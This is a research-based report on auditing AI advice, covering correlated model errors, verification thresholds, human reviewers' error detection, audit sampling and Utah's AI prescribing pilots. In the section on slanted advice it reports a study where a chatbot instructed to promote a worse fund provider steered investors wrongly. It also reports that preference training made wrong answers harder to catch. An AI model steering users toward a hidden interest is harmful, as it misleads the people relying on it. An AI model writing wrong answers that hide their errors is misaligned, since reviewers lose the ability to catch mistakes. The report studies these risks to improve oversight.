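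GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Surprising events make some correlation unavoidable, but they affect human forecasters too.

Some pairs of models fail more independently than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for such pairs among 38 models by measuring how well a file-compression program compressed their ordinary answers together. Texts with shared patterns compress better as a pair. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, the tendency to give the same wrong answers was 0.167 among the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.086 among the least alike. Differences in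 what the answers meant predicted almost none of this tendency. The relationship between compression and shared errors is modest, and a department with graded questions can instead count the errors two models share.

### What shared errors cost

The department's $150 check catches 70% of wrong answers, and the total cost is $1,160 per question. Suppose the checker is a model that tends to share half of the adviser's errors. If it catches 20% of those and 70% of the rest, its detection rate is 45%. The cost becomes

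$150 + $2,000 × (0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.10) + 0.05 × 0.55 × $50,000

which is $1,760. Escaped errors rise from 15 to between 27 and 28 a year. Even if the model's check were free, the cost would be $1,610.

The range of error rates at which checking is the best policy also narrows, from 1.0–10.2% to 1.6–5.9%. The department's adviser, with an error rate of 5%, is still within that range, but if the rate were above 5.9%, the department would do better to send everything to counsel.

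If the department tests the checker by planting errors in correct answers, it won't learn whether the checker catches the mistakes that both models tend to make, because the adviser didn't make the planted errors. It should test the checker on the adviser's own errors from past audits. There are about 50 of these a year, and if the checker catches 35 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate is 55% to 82%.

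### Sending disagreements to counsel

A reviewer that rewrites answers can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the department instead sends disagreements to counsel, a second model's mistaken objection to a right answer costs at most $2,000.

Suppose both models err on 5% of questions, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. When the adviser is wrong, the second model is also wrong with probability

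0.05 + 0.95ρ

If ρ is 0.56, as it is among the frontier judges, that comes to 58%. The table covers yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match, and doesn't include the models' fees.

| Second model | Questions sent to counsel | Escaped errors per year | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, unrelated to the adviser's | 95 | 2.5 | $315 |
| 5% errors, correlation 0.56 | 42 | 29 | $1,539 |
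| 34% errors, correlation 0.07 | 342 | 24 | $1,894 |

The last row represents a small open-weight model. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, such models were wrong about a third of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of frontier models. The department gains little from that independence because the small model is wrong so often. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier judges doubled the independent evidence, yet the larger panel was less accurate than a panel of just the three judges from GPT, Claude and Grok.

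Using a second model works better for open questions, because two wrong answers may differ. If the two models in the middle row gave the same wrong answer only 60% of the time when both were wrong, the cost would fall to about $980, which is less than the cost with the $150 check. But a person or another model would then have to decide whether two differently worded answers disagree.

Flagging also suits this department better than selection. In the middle row, the second model is right on 21 of the adviser's 50 errors. A selector that corrected 15% of those errors would prevent about three a year and save $157,000. Sending all 42 disagreements to counsel costs $84,000 and prevents all 21 errors, for a net saving of about $961,000. Selection makes more sense for users who have no counsel to ask or whose mistakes cost little.

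*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a signal that takes less computation because the second model doesn't have to write its own answer. Instead, the second model reads the first model's answer, and the method calculates the probability it assigns to each word. If the first model writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 and the second model assigns "1942" a low probability, the date is probably wrong. On multiple-choice questions, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On some trivia questions, the first model's uncertainty was the better guide. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

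According to Gorbett and Jana, comparing two complete answers detects errors better but takes 10 to 100 times as much computing. At the department's prices, the extra cost hardly matters.

### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A quick check by a model can determine which answers need a more thorough one. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) call these weak and strong verification in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. If the weak check gives a well-calibrated probability that an answer is right, the best policy is to reject answers whose probability falls below one threshold, accept those above a second, higher threshold, and send the rest for a strong check.

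Suppose the AI suggests ways to save tax. A good suggestion is worth $10,000, acting on a bad one costs $50,000, and counsel can tell them apart for $2,000. The expected loss from each action is:

- accepting: (1 − w) × $50,000
- rejecting: w × $10,000
- asking counsel: $2,000

The department should reject suggestions with less than a 20% chance of being right, accept those with more than a 96% chance, and ask counsel about the others. If it rejects the answer to a question that it has to resolve, such as how much notice to give an employee, it has to get another answer or ask counsel.

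Like confidence scores, a weak check must be sharp as well as calibrated to be useful. Kiyani and colleagues call a check sharp when its scores are often close to 0 or 1.

Their algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results arrive. If the department never had counsel look at accepted answers, it would never learn that the weak check was letting errors through. The algorithm therefore sends a small random share of the confident cases for a strong check as well. Whenever a strong check finds a wrong answer, the acceptance threshold changes by

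η × (1 − α)/q if the answer scored above the threshold, or −η × α/q if it did not

Here α is the share of wrong answers that the user is willing to accept, η sets the step size, and q is the chance that an answer with that score gets a strong check. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.095 when a one-in-ten random check catches a wrong answer that would otherwise have been accepted. A wrong answer from the middle group, where every answer gets a strong check, lowers it by only 0.0005. A similar rule moves the lower threshold.

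The number of strong checks saved depends on how decisive the weak check's scores are. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the strong check solved 44.2% of puzzles and took an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87, which is 46% fewer checks. On the hardest maths problems, where the weak scores were less decisive, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8. It lost accuracy there roughly in proportion to the checks it saved.

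The algorithm guarantees that the share of wrong answers accepted will stay close to α, whatever the mix of questions. But the guarantee includes an allowance for chance, part of which is √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)), where N is the number of wrong answers so far, q is the share of answers checked at random and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 50 wrong answers a year, a one-in-ten random check and δ at 5%, this part alone is 1.32, or 132 percentage points, after the first year. The department could still use the two thresholds, but the guarantee would be uninformative for many years.

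### Checking parts of an answer

A checker that can't judge a whole memo may still be able to confirm a date, a quotation or the wording of a clause. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses such partial checks to choose among several answers to the same question. The method lists the claims that can be checked and records whether each answer includes, contradicts or omits each one, so a single check can count in favour of some answers and against others. It first runs the checks most likely to change the final choice, relative to the resources they need.

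Suppose the department has four answers on whether a late delivery allows it to cancel a contract. According to two of them, it must first send a written warning, and according to the other two, it need not. All four are based on Kansas law. Reading the warning clause would rule out two answers. Checking which law governs the contract wouldn't separate the answers, so the method would give that check no value. The department should value it more highly, because if Kansas law doesn't apply, all four answers share a mistake and the department can escalate the question. Models often make the same mistakes, so an assumption shared by every answer may be the one most worth checking.

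Partial checks can save a lot of work. If 64 answers cover every possible combination of six yes-or-no claims, six reliable checks identify the right answer. Checking whole answers one at a time would take 60 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. Real sets of answers seldom cover every combination. On four collections of questions about medical images, Zhang and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each question, and at least one was right for 62% to 82% of the questions. Partial checks found the right answer to some questions on which the most common answer was wrong, but they couldn't when all 16 answers were wrong.

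A second model's memo, written independently, may help reveal what the first one left out. If only one memo includes the question of what the department told the supplier after the late delivery, a lawyer can settle that question before acting on either memo.

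## Having people check each answer

The running example assumes that a $150 check catches 70% of wrong answers. If a staff lawyer does the checking, that figure depends on how well the lawyer can tell good AI advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two ways to fail at this, over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

### How many errors professionals catch

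Researchers can measure detection by planting errors in AI advice and counting how many people correct them. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before "sending" it. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal properly with the errors, which suggests a detection rate of 25% to 35%. According to Medical Economics, 19 of the 20 sent at least one faulty reply. The estimate is rough because the study used only four errors and 20 physicians, but if the legal department's lawyers caught only 30% of wrong answers, sending every question to counsel would be cheaper than checking.

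A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the others. Since only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the overall difference. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The paper does not report how many errors the physicians noticed. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether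 flawed advice was worse than none.

Planted errors may differ from the ones an AI system makes by itself. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied a system's own errors in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 simulated consultations, some of them with an AI system that listened and suggested diagnoses. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time. In the other consultations, the system ran in the background without showing doctors its suggestions, and their first diagnosis still matched its wrong ones 39% of the time. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Much of the apparent over-reliance may therefore have come from doctors and the AI making the same mistakes independently. Overall, the AI raised the share of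 consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62% to 75%. At least one author is affiliated with the system's maker.

Experience helps people somewhat in catching wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggestion was wrong, professional tutors decided wrongly 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%.

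The closest evidence on lawyers comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial in which law students completed six legal tasks. The researchers planted no errors, but they counted hallucinations (invented facts or cases). The 127 students produced about as many hallucinations with a tool that draws on legal sources as without AI, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). AI World (2026) reports that a reasoning model without such sources added new ones.

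The department's detection rate would probably differ from the rates in these experiments. The advice in the experiments was wrong about 20% to 50% of the time, whereas the department's adviser is wrong 5% of the time. Lawyers who find an error only every few weeks may pay less attention than participants who know that researchers are watching.

### Rejecting good advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first judgement, people kept their own answer in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong, but they also rejected its advice in 66% of cases where it was right. They were mostly sticking with their first answer rather than detecting the AI's errors.

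In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a system gave correct advice 75% of the time, and participants responded appropriately in 62% to 67% of trials, depending on how much detail they saw. Participants would have scored 75% by following every suggestion. They followed more detailed advice more often, but the detail did not help them tell good suggestions from bad.

When the legal department rejects good advice, it loses only counsel's fee, but a patient who rejects correct advice to go to hospital may be harmed as much as one who follows wrong advice to stay at home.

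### Faster work and more convincing mistakes

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports the best-known experiment on professionals using AI, run in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, then the leading model. In this group, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced better answers than those without it.

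The other 373 consultants advised a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet that seemed complete and interview notes with details that changed what the figures meant. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without substantial guidance.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Time saved | Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) |
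|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | – | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 18% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training in writing prompts | 60% | 30% | 7.3 |

Together, the two groups with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The trained group was the fastest and least accurate, though the gap in accuracy between the two AI groups could be due to chance. The training may have taught consultants to get more out of the model without teaching them when to doubt it.

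The graders who rated coherence did not know the right answer. Even among wrong recommendations, they gave higher marks to those written with AI. A senior lawyer who judges a junior's memo by how well it argues could likewise approve one that is wrong.

Consultants in the experiment had relevant expertise and bonuses at stake, but did not recognise that the task was different from ones GPT-4 handled well. The researchers used only one task, chosen so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment does not show how often AI misleads consultants. GPT-4 is also more than three years old now, and newer models might solve the task easily.

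### Whether explanations expose errors

AI systems usually give reasons for their answers, and a checker might hope that bad reasons would reveal a wrong answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, devised a score for how far this is true. A rater first judges whether an answer is right without seeing the explanation. A second judgement takes the explanation into account. The researchers sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was right. The score is the accuracy of the second judgements, averaged across the four groups.

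Suppose that, with explanations, raters correctly judge 95% of the right answers they had already accepted, 70% of the right answers they had doubted, 85% of the wrong answers they had caught, and 50% of the wrong answers that had fooled them. The score is

(0.95 + 0.70 + 0.85 + 0.50)/4 = 0.75

The score weights right and wrong answers equally, so a rater who fails to catch wrong answers can't score well just because most answers are right. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but scores only 0.5.

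In a small test, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. For the rest of the study, the researchers used language models as raters, whose judgements agreed moderately well with the students'.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score lowest for ease of checking, mainly because raters missed more of their wrong answers. This may be partly because the questions that strong models get wrong are difficult, although the score partly adjusts for difficulty. Training on human preferences also seemed to make errors harder to find. On school maths problems, explanations exposed 72% of one small model's most deceptive wrong answers before this training and 60% after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made wrong answers more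 fluent and removed clues to the errors.

A department that buys a better adviser should therefore measure its detection rate again. Suppose it replaces the adviser that is wrong 5% of the time with the one that is wrong 2% of the time, and detection falls from 70% to 50%. Ten wrong answers a year would go undetected, compared with 15 before. The better adviser is still worth having, but the department would have expected only six undetected errors if it had assumed that detection would stay at 70%.

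Two changes reliably helped raters. For maths, a model compared the answer with alternative answers and showed where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. Both gave raters information that the original explanation lacked. Clearer formatting, simpler language and expressions of doubt did not reliably help.

### Slanted advice

An adviser may also have an interest in the decision. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested this in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, with an online experiment at the University of Bayreuth. Participants decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to invest in an index fund, then chose between two providers of the same fund. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while B charged 6 units and 3%. Before any gains or losses, someone investing 100 units would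 have 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units with A and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with B. Whatever the market does, B is better for anyone investing at least 67 units, and A is better below that.

Some of the investors got advice from a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini and was instructed to promote either A or B, chosen at random. In one version, investors learnt that the chatbot came from their bank and that another participant, acting as the bank, would earn a bonus depending on their choice. Other investors consulted people who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular provider. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider.

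| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot therefore raised good choices by 23.6 points or lowered them by 29.3, depending on its instructions. Disclosing the bank's interest made no significant difference. Both chatbots moved investors more than lay advisers did. Financial advisers came closer to the chatbots' effect. When they promoted the worse provider, their effect was not significantly different from the chatbots', but only 200 investors consulted them.

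Being good at the task did little to protect investors from bad advice. Of those who put in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse provider.

#### Finding a slant

An investor who asked the chatbot once would have had trouble noticing its slant. A chatbot instructed to promote A gives correct advice to everyone investing 66 units or less. It can also defend A to people investing more by pointing to the fund's low purchase fee, which is a real advantage.

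The slant becomes obvious when someone asks about many amounts. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally about 1,000 random amounts between 15 and 100, it identified the better provider 99% of the time. A version that always recommended A would be right for only about 60% of those amounts, and all its errors would favour A.

Suppose the legal department's AI vendor also owns an arbitration service, and the AI often recommends arbitration clauses that name that service. Such clauses are often sensible, so a lawyer checking one contract might have no reason to object. The department could instead put 100 past questions to the system twice, swapping the names of the vendor's service and a competitor's the second time. If 12 recommendations move towards whichever service has the vendor's name and two move away from it, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an unbiased system would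 produce a split at least that favourable to the vendor less than 1% of the time. The test can reveal bias that checking each answer might miss, which is a strong reason to examine the adviser as well.

A second opinion may not remove the slant from an adviser's recommendation. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser who can predict what a client's own AI assistant will recommend. Suppose the adviser wants the client to pay $100,000 to settle a claim, the assistant suggests $80,000, and the client averages the two recommendations. If the client always consults the assistant, the adviser can recommend $120,000 and the client will pay $100,000. If the client consults it half the time, the adviser's best recommendation in the model is $104,000, and the client pays either $92,000 or $104,000. The adviser has least control when it can't tell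 whether the client will seek a second opinion. This result is theoretical, and a client who noticed the exaggeration might stop trusting the adviser.

### Getting more from human reviewers

#### Recording one's own view first

People tend to defer more to an AI if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports this effect among lay people and physicians. To limit this, a lawyer could write down a short answer before reading the AI's.

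This will probably also increase under-reliance, since people in Berger and colleagues' data seldom abandoned a first judgement, but the department can tolerate some. If the practice raised detection from 30% to 50% but doubled false alarms from 10% to 20%, it would save $480 per question in errors and add $190 in counsel's fees. It would then be worthwhile if the lawyer's extra time cost less than $290 per question.

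How reviewers engage with the advice may matter too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts meant to make people think about an AI's plan before accepting its draft. People who had to consider the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, while those who got "what if" questions accepted the most. The evidence for a general warning is weaker. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of the others, but these self-reports don't show whether they caught each error.

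#### Demanding sources that are easy to check

People are more likely to defer to an AI's answer the harder it is to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. They check the output much better when they can compare it with something they know. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who review notes of their own consultations can remember what the patient said, but they still find omissions harder to spot than mistakes.

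Legal AI tools sometimes cite real cases for principles those cases don't support, as a public defender reports in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). The department should ask the AI for the exact passage behind each claim and have the lawyer read it in the original document, since the AI may misquote it.

#### Getting a blind second opinion

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI answer separately. The organisation uses their answer if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. The researchers simulated this method by recombining judgements that people had made without AI help. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points on average. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

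The gain came from accepting more good advice. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer in only 47% of cases, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice and could keep their own first answer. At the legal department's prices, accepting more good advice isn't worth accepting more bad advice too, so the department should keep the blind first opinion but send disagreements to counsel.

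An AI's agreement can also mislead people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions with AI help missed only 3.9% of the opportunities for AI to correct them. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, that figure rose to 64.5%.

#### Planting errors to measure reviewers

The department can copy Biro and colleagues' design by inserting known errors into the answers its lawyers review, and removing any they miss before anyone acts on them. If a lawyer catches 14 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 46% to 88%. That is too wide for comparing individual lawyers, but pooling the results of several would give a useful average. The AI's real past errors make the best test, as they do for a model checker. The department should also count how many right answers the lawyers flag, because a lawyer who flags everything would catch every error.

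#### Making fewer but deeper checks

Suppose the department has $150,000 a year for checking. It could spend $150 on a quick check of each of 1,000 answers, or $400 on a thorough check of each of 375. If quick checks catch 30% of errors, they find 15 of the 50 wrong answers. If thorough checks catch 90%, they find about 17 when the department picks the 375 answers at random, and 36 when it uses confidence scores to pick a group containing 40 of the errors.

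The advantage of targeted thorough checks depends on quick checks being poor. If quick checks caught 70% of errors, they would find 35, about as many as the targeted thorough checks. The experiments provide little direct evidence about this trade-off, so the department should measure both detection rates with planted errors before changing its policy.

### When a reviewer adds little

A reviewer who is much less accurate than the adviser can make the results worse. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of difficult kidney cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the AI, so the shortfall came mostly from correct suggestions they didn't adopt.

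*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of studies, but on average the combination did slightly worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

As with a second model, the harm comes from letting the reviewer overrule the adviser. Even a weak reviewer can be useful if a more reliable expert settles the objections. Suppose a lawyer flags half of the department's 50 wrong answers and 10% of its 950 right ones. That makes 120 objections, 25 of them justified. If the lawyer replaces all 120 answers, the department loses 95 right answers and corrects at most 25 wrong ones. If the lawyer sends them to counsel instead, the department pays $240,000 and avoids $1.25 million in losses.

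Private users often have no such expert. When the AI is much more accurate than they are, they will usually do better by choosing a good system than by second-guessing its answers. Checking still helps when an answer depends on information that the user has and the AI doesn't. The business owner with the late shipment may know little contract law, but she can tell if the answer is wrong about what she told the supplier.

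## Reducing the checks as an adviser proves itself

A department that checks every answer also builds a record of how often its adviser is wrong, which it can use to decide whether it has chosen the right adviser. If the record is good enough, the department can begin to trust the adviser and check less.

### What a year of checks shows

The $150 check catches only 70% of wrong answers, so the department has to allow for the rest when it reads its own records. If counsel confirms x errors among the n answers checked, the 95% upper bound on the adviser's error rate is the usual audit bound divided by the detection rate:

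BETA.INV(0.95, x + 1, n − x)/0.7

With two confirmed errors in 1,000 answers, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.90%, below the break-even rate of 1.04%. With three, it is 1.1%, slightly above it. If no errors turn up, 412 checked answers are enough, which takes about five months of questions. Using audits by counsel to show that the error rate is below break-even would cost $576,000, whereas these checks were worth buying anyway.

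The result depends on the detection rate, which is an estimate. If the check catches only 55% of errors, two confirmed errors in 1,000 answers give a bound of 1.14%, and the department should keep checking every answer.

The department's present adviser, which errs on 5% of questions, would produce about 35 confirmed errors a year, and a system that errs on 2% would produce about 14, both far too many to qualify. A system that errs on 0.5% of questions has about a one-in-three chance of producing two or fewer confirmed errors in its first year, and one that errs on 0.2% has an 83% chance.

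Low-stakes questions can qualify for reduced checks much sooner. Where an error costs $10,000, the break-even error rate is about 6%, and 70 checked answers without a confirmed error are enough. The department should therefore keep a separate record for each level of stakes and relax checks on the lowest-stakes group first.

### The procedure

1. Test several systems on the department's own past questions and shortlist the best.
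2. Send the questions that could ruin the company to counsel, however good the adviser's record becomes.
3. Check every other answer at first. For each one, record the type of question, the version of the system, the checker's verdict and any answer from counsel.
4. Fix the error bound and the review dates in advance. At each review, move a group of questions to sampling if its bound is below the break-even rate.
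5. Choose the sampled answers at random, and record any extra checks of doubtful answers separately.
6. Return to full checking if the sample or some other trigger suggests that the record no longer applies.

### Inspection in factories

Manufacturers have long reduced inspection in a similar way. A buyer first qualifies a supplier, for example by examining its quality controls and testing early deliveries. The buyer can then test some items from each delivery and accept or reject the whole delivery based on the result, a method called acceptance sampling. Under one common plan, the buyer tests 80 items and accepts the delivery if at most two are defective. A large delivery with 1% defects passes about 95% of the time, and one with 5% defects passes about 23% of the time.

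The international standard for such plans, ISO 2859-1, includes rules for switching between levels of inspection. The buyer starts with normal inspection and tightens it after rejecting two of five or fewer consecutive deliveries. Five acceptances in a row restore normal inspection. If the buyer rejects five deliveries in total under tightened inspection, it stops accepting the product under the plan until the supplier has fixed the problem. After a long run of good results, the buyer may use reduced inspection, which takes smaller samples, but one rejection ends it.

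Skip-lot inspection lets a buyer with enough good results leave some deliveries uninspected. It grew out of a plan for production lines that the statistician Harold Dodge published in 1943. Under his plan, an inspector examines every item until a set number in a row are good, then examines only a random fraction, and goes back to examining every item after finding a defect. Dodge's plan suits AI advice better than acceptance sampling does, because answers arrive one at a time and the department can't send back a month's worth.

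The department also has too few questions for monthly batches to work well. It gets about 83 answers a month. If it audits 20 of them and accepts the month's answers if it finds no errors, a month with four wrong answers will still pass about a third of the time.

Under Deming's all-or-none rule, checking only a quarter of the answers is never the best choice, but the rule assumes a stable error rate. The reason to check a sample is that the rate can change without anyone noticing. A sample catches few of the adviser's current errors, but it shows the department whether the adviser is still good enough to follow.

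### How many errors escape before the alarm

Suppose the department audits a random share a of answers before acting on them, the audits are perfect, and one failure restores full checking. Each wrong answer has a chance a of being in the sample, so on average the department gets 1/a wrong answers up to and including the first one it catches. The number that escape is therefore

1/a − 1 = (1 − a)/a

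The adviser's error rate does not appear in the formula. A lower rate delays the alarm but doesn't change the average number of errors that go undetected before it.

| Share audited | Escaped errors before the alarm | Loss | Questions until the alarm at 5% errors | Questions until the alarm at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $50,000 | 40 | 200 |
| 25% | 3 | $150,000 | 80 | 400 |
| 10% | 9 | $450,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
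| 5% | 19 | $950,000 | 400 | 2,000 |

These are averages, and bad luck can make the loss much larger. With a 25% sample, there is about a 6% chance that ten or more errors escape before the first alarm (0.75¹⁰), at a cost of at least $500,000. If the department acts on answers first and audits them later, the error that sets off the alarm does harm too, so the average at 25% is four harmful errors instead of three. If each audit catches only a share s of errors, the number that escape becomes

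(1 − as)/(as)

A quarter sample with a check that catches 90% of errors lets 3.4 through on average.

#### False alarms

One failure does not prove that the adviser has become worse. At a steady 1% error rate, just below break-even, five audits a week will find an error about once every 20 weeks. If the department then checks everything until it has seen 100 correct answers in a row, it will need about 173 answers on average, or nine weeks. It would be checking everything nearly a third of the time, even though the adviser's error rate never changed.

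Waiting for a second failure would make these alarms about half as frequent, but it would also double the average number of escaped errors, from three to six at a 25% sample. A reasonable compromise is to look at similar questions after the first failure, and to restore full checking at once if the error was serious or a second soon follows.

#### What the sample costs

Counsel's audits catch every error but are expensive. With an adviser that errs on 0.5% of questions, having counsel audit a quarter of the answers would cost $688 per question, including the cost of errors that escape, while running the $150 check on every answer would cost $431. Sampling saves money only with a cheaper audit. Running the $400 check, which catches 90% of errors, on a quarter of the answers lowers the cost to $346.

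Following this adviser without any checks would cost $250 per question, so the sample adds about $96,000 a year. It limits the damage if the adviser deteriorates. If the error rate jumps to 5% at the start of a year, the department loses $2.5 million without a sample, assuming nobody notices. With a sample, the alarm comes after about 89 questions on average, full checking resumes, and the year costs about $1.24 million. Leaving false alarms aside, the sample pays for itself if the chance of such a jump is more than about 7% a year.

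### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is reducing physician checks in stages in a pilot of AI prescribing. Nolla Derm, an app from Nolla Health, analyses photographs of a patient's face and a medical history, and can prescribe topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week until the pilot ends on October 5, 2027.

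*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) counts prescriptions instead of patients. This could matter because three prescriptions for one patient provide less evidence than one prescription for each of three patients.

The state's own account is stricter in some ways. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says two independent physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the app must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases and never miss a hard stop. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a case or passes it to a person, for example when a patient is pregnant. Reviews are then weekly, and later there are monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. The company must follow the safety protocol attached to its contract with the state. *Agreement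 Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows changes to that protocol only in writing with every party's signature.

#### What the stages could show

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the state could be 95% confident that the app's error rate was below about 3%. If they still found none after 500 cases, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. These results would be useful evidence about ordinary errors in a low-risk treatment, but neither could rule out a serious reaction that affects one patient in 5,000.

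The bounds also describe the average patient. If ten of the first 100 patients had a skin condition that resembles acne, and the app handled all ten correctly, its error rate on such patients could still be as high as 26%. A physician who sees the app's recommendation before deciding may also approve a mistake. And no one can tell from a daily review how well a treatment will work over three months.

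Requiring 95% agreement is a much weaker standard than requiring no errors. It may be reasonable here, because a disagreement is not always the app's mistake and a poor choice of acne cream is usually easy to correct. For the legal department, a 5% error rate would be nearly five times the break-even rate.

Evidence accumulates slowly once sampling begins. With 10% audits, reviewing another 500 cases takes 5,000 prescriptions. Because the audits happen afterwards, an average of ten faulty prescriptions would reach patients before an audit found one, unless a patient or pharmacist reported a problem first. The state also requires the company to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the app then loses its autonomy and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription.

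Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases, but that figure predates the pilot, which is only two months old.

#### Results from prescription renewals

An older Utah pilot has produced more evidence. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has handled requests to renew about 190 medicines. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report the state published after about three months, said that a clinician still had to authorise every request and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit.

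The state originally planned to let Doctronic advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but later changed the rule to 250 within each group of medicines. This is a large improvement because 250 clean cases spread evenly over ten groups would give a bound of about 11% for each group, compared with 1.2% for a group with 250 cases of its own.

The stricter rule also slows progress. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a health-care newsletter article that draws on reporting by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and KUER. At most two groups of medicines could therefore have reached 250 completed renewals.

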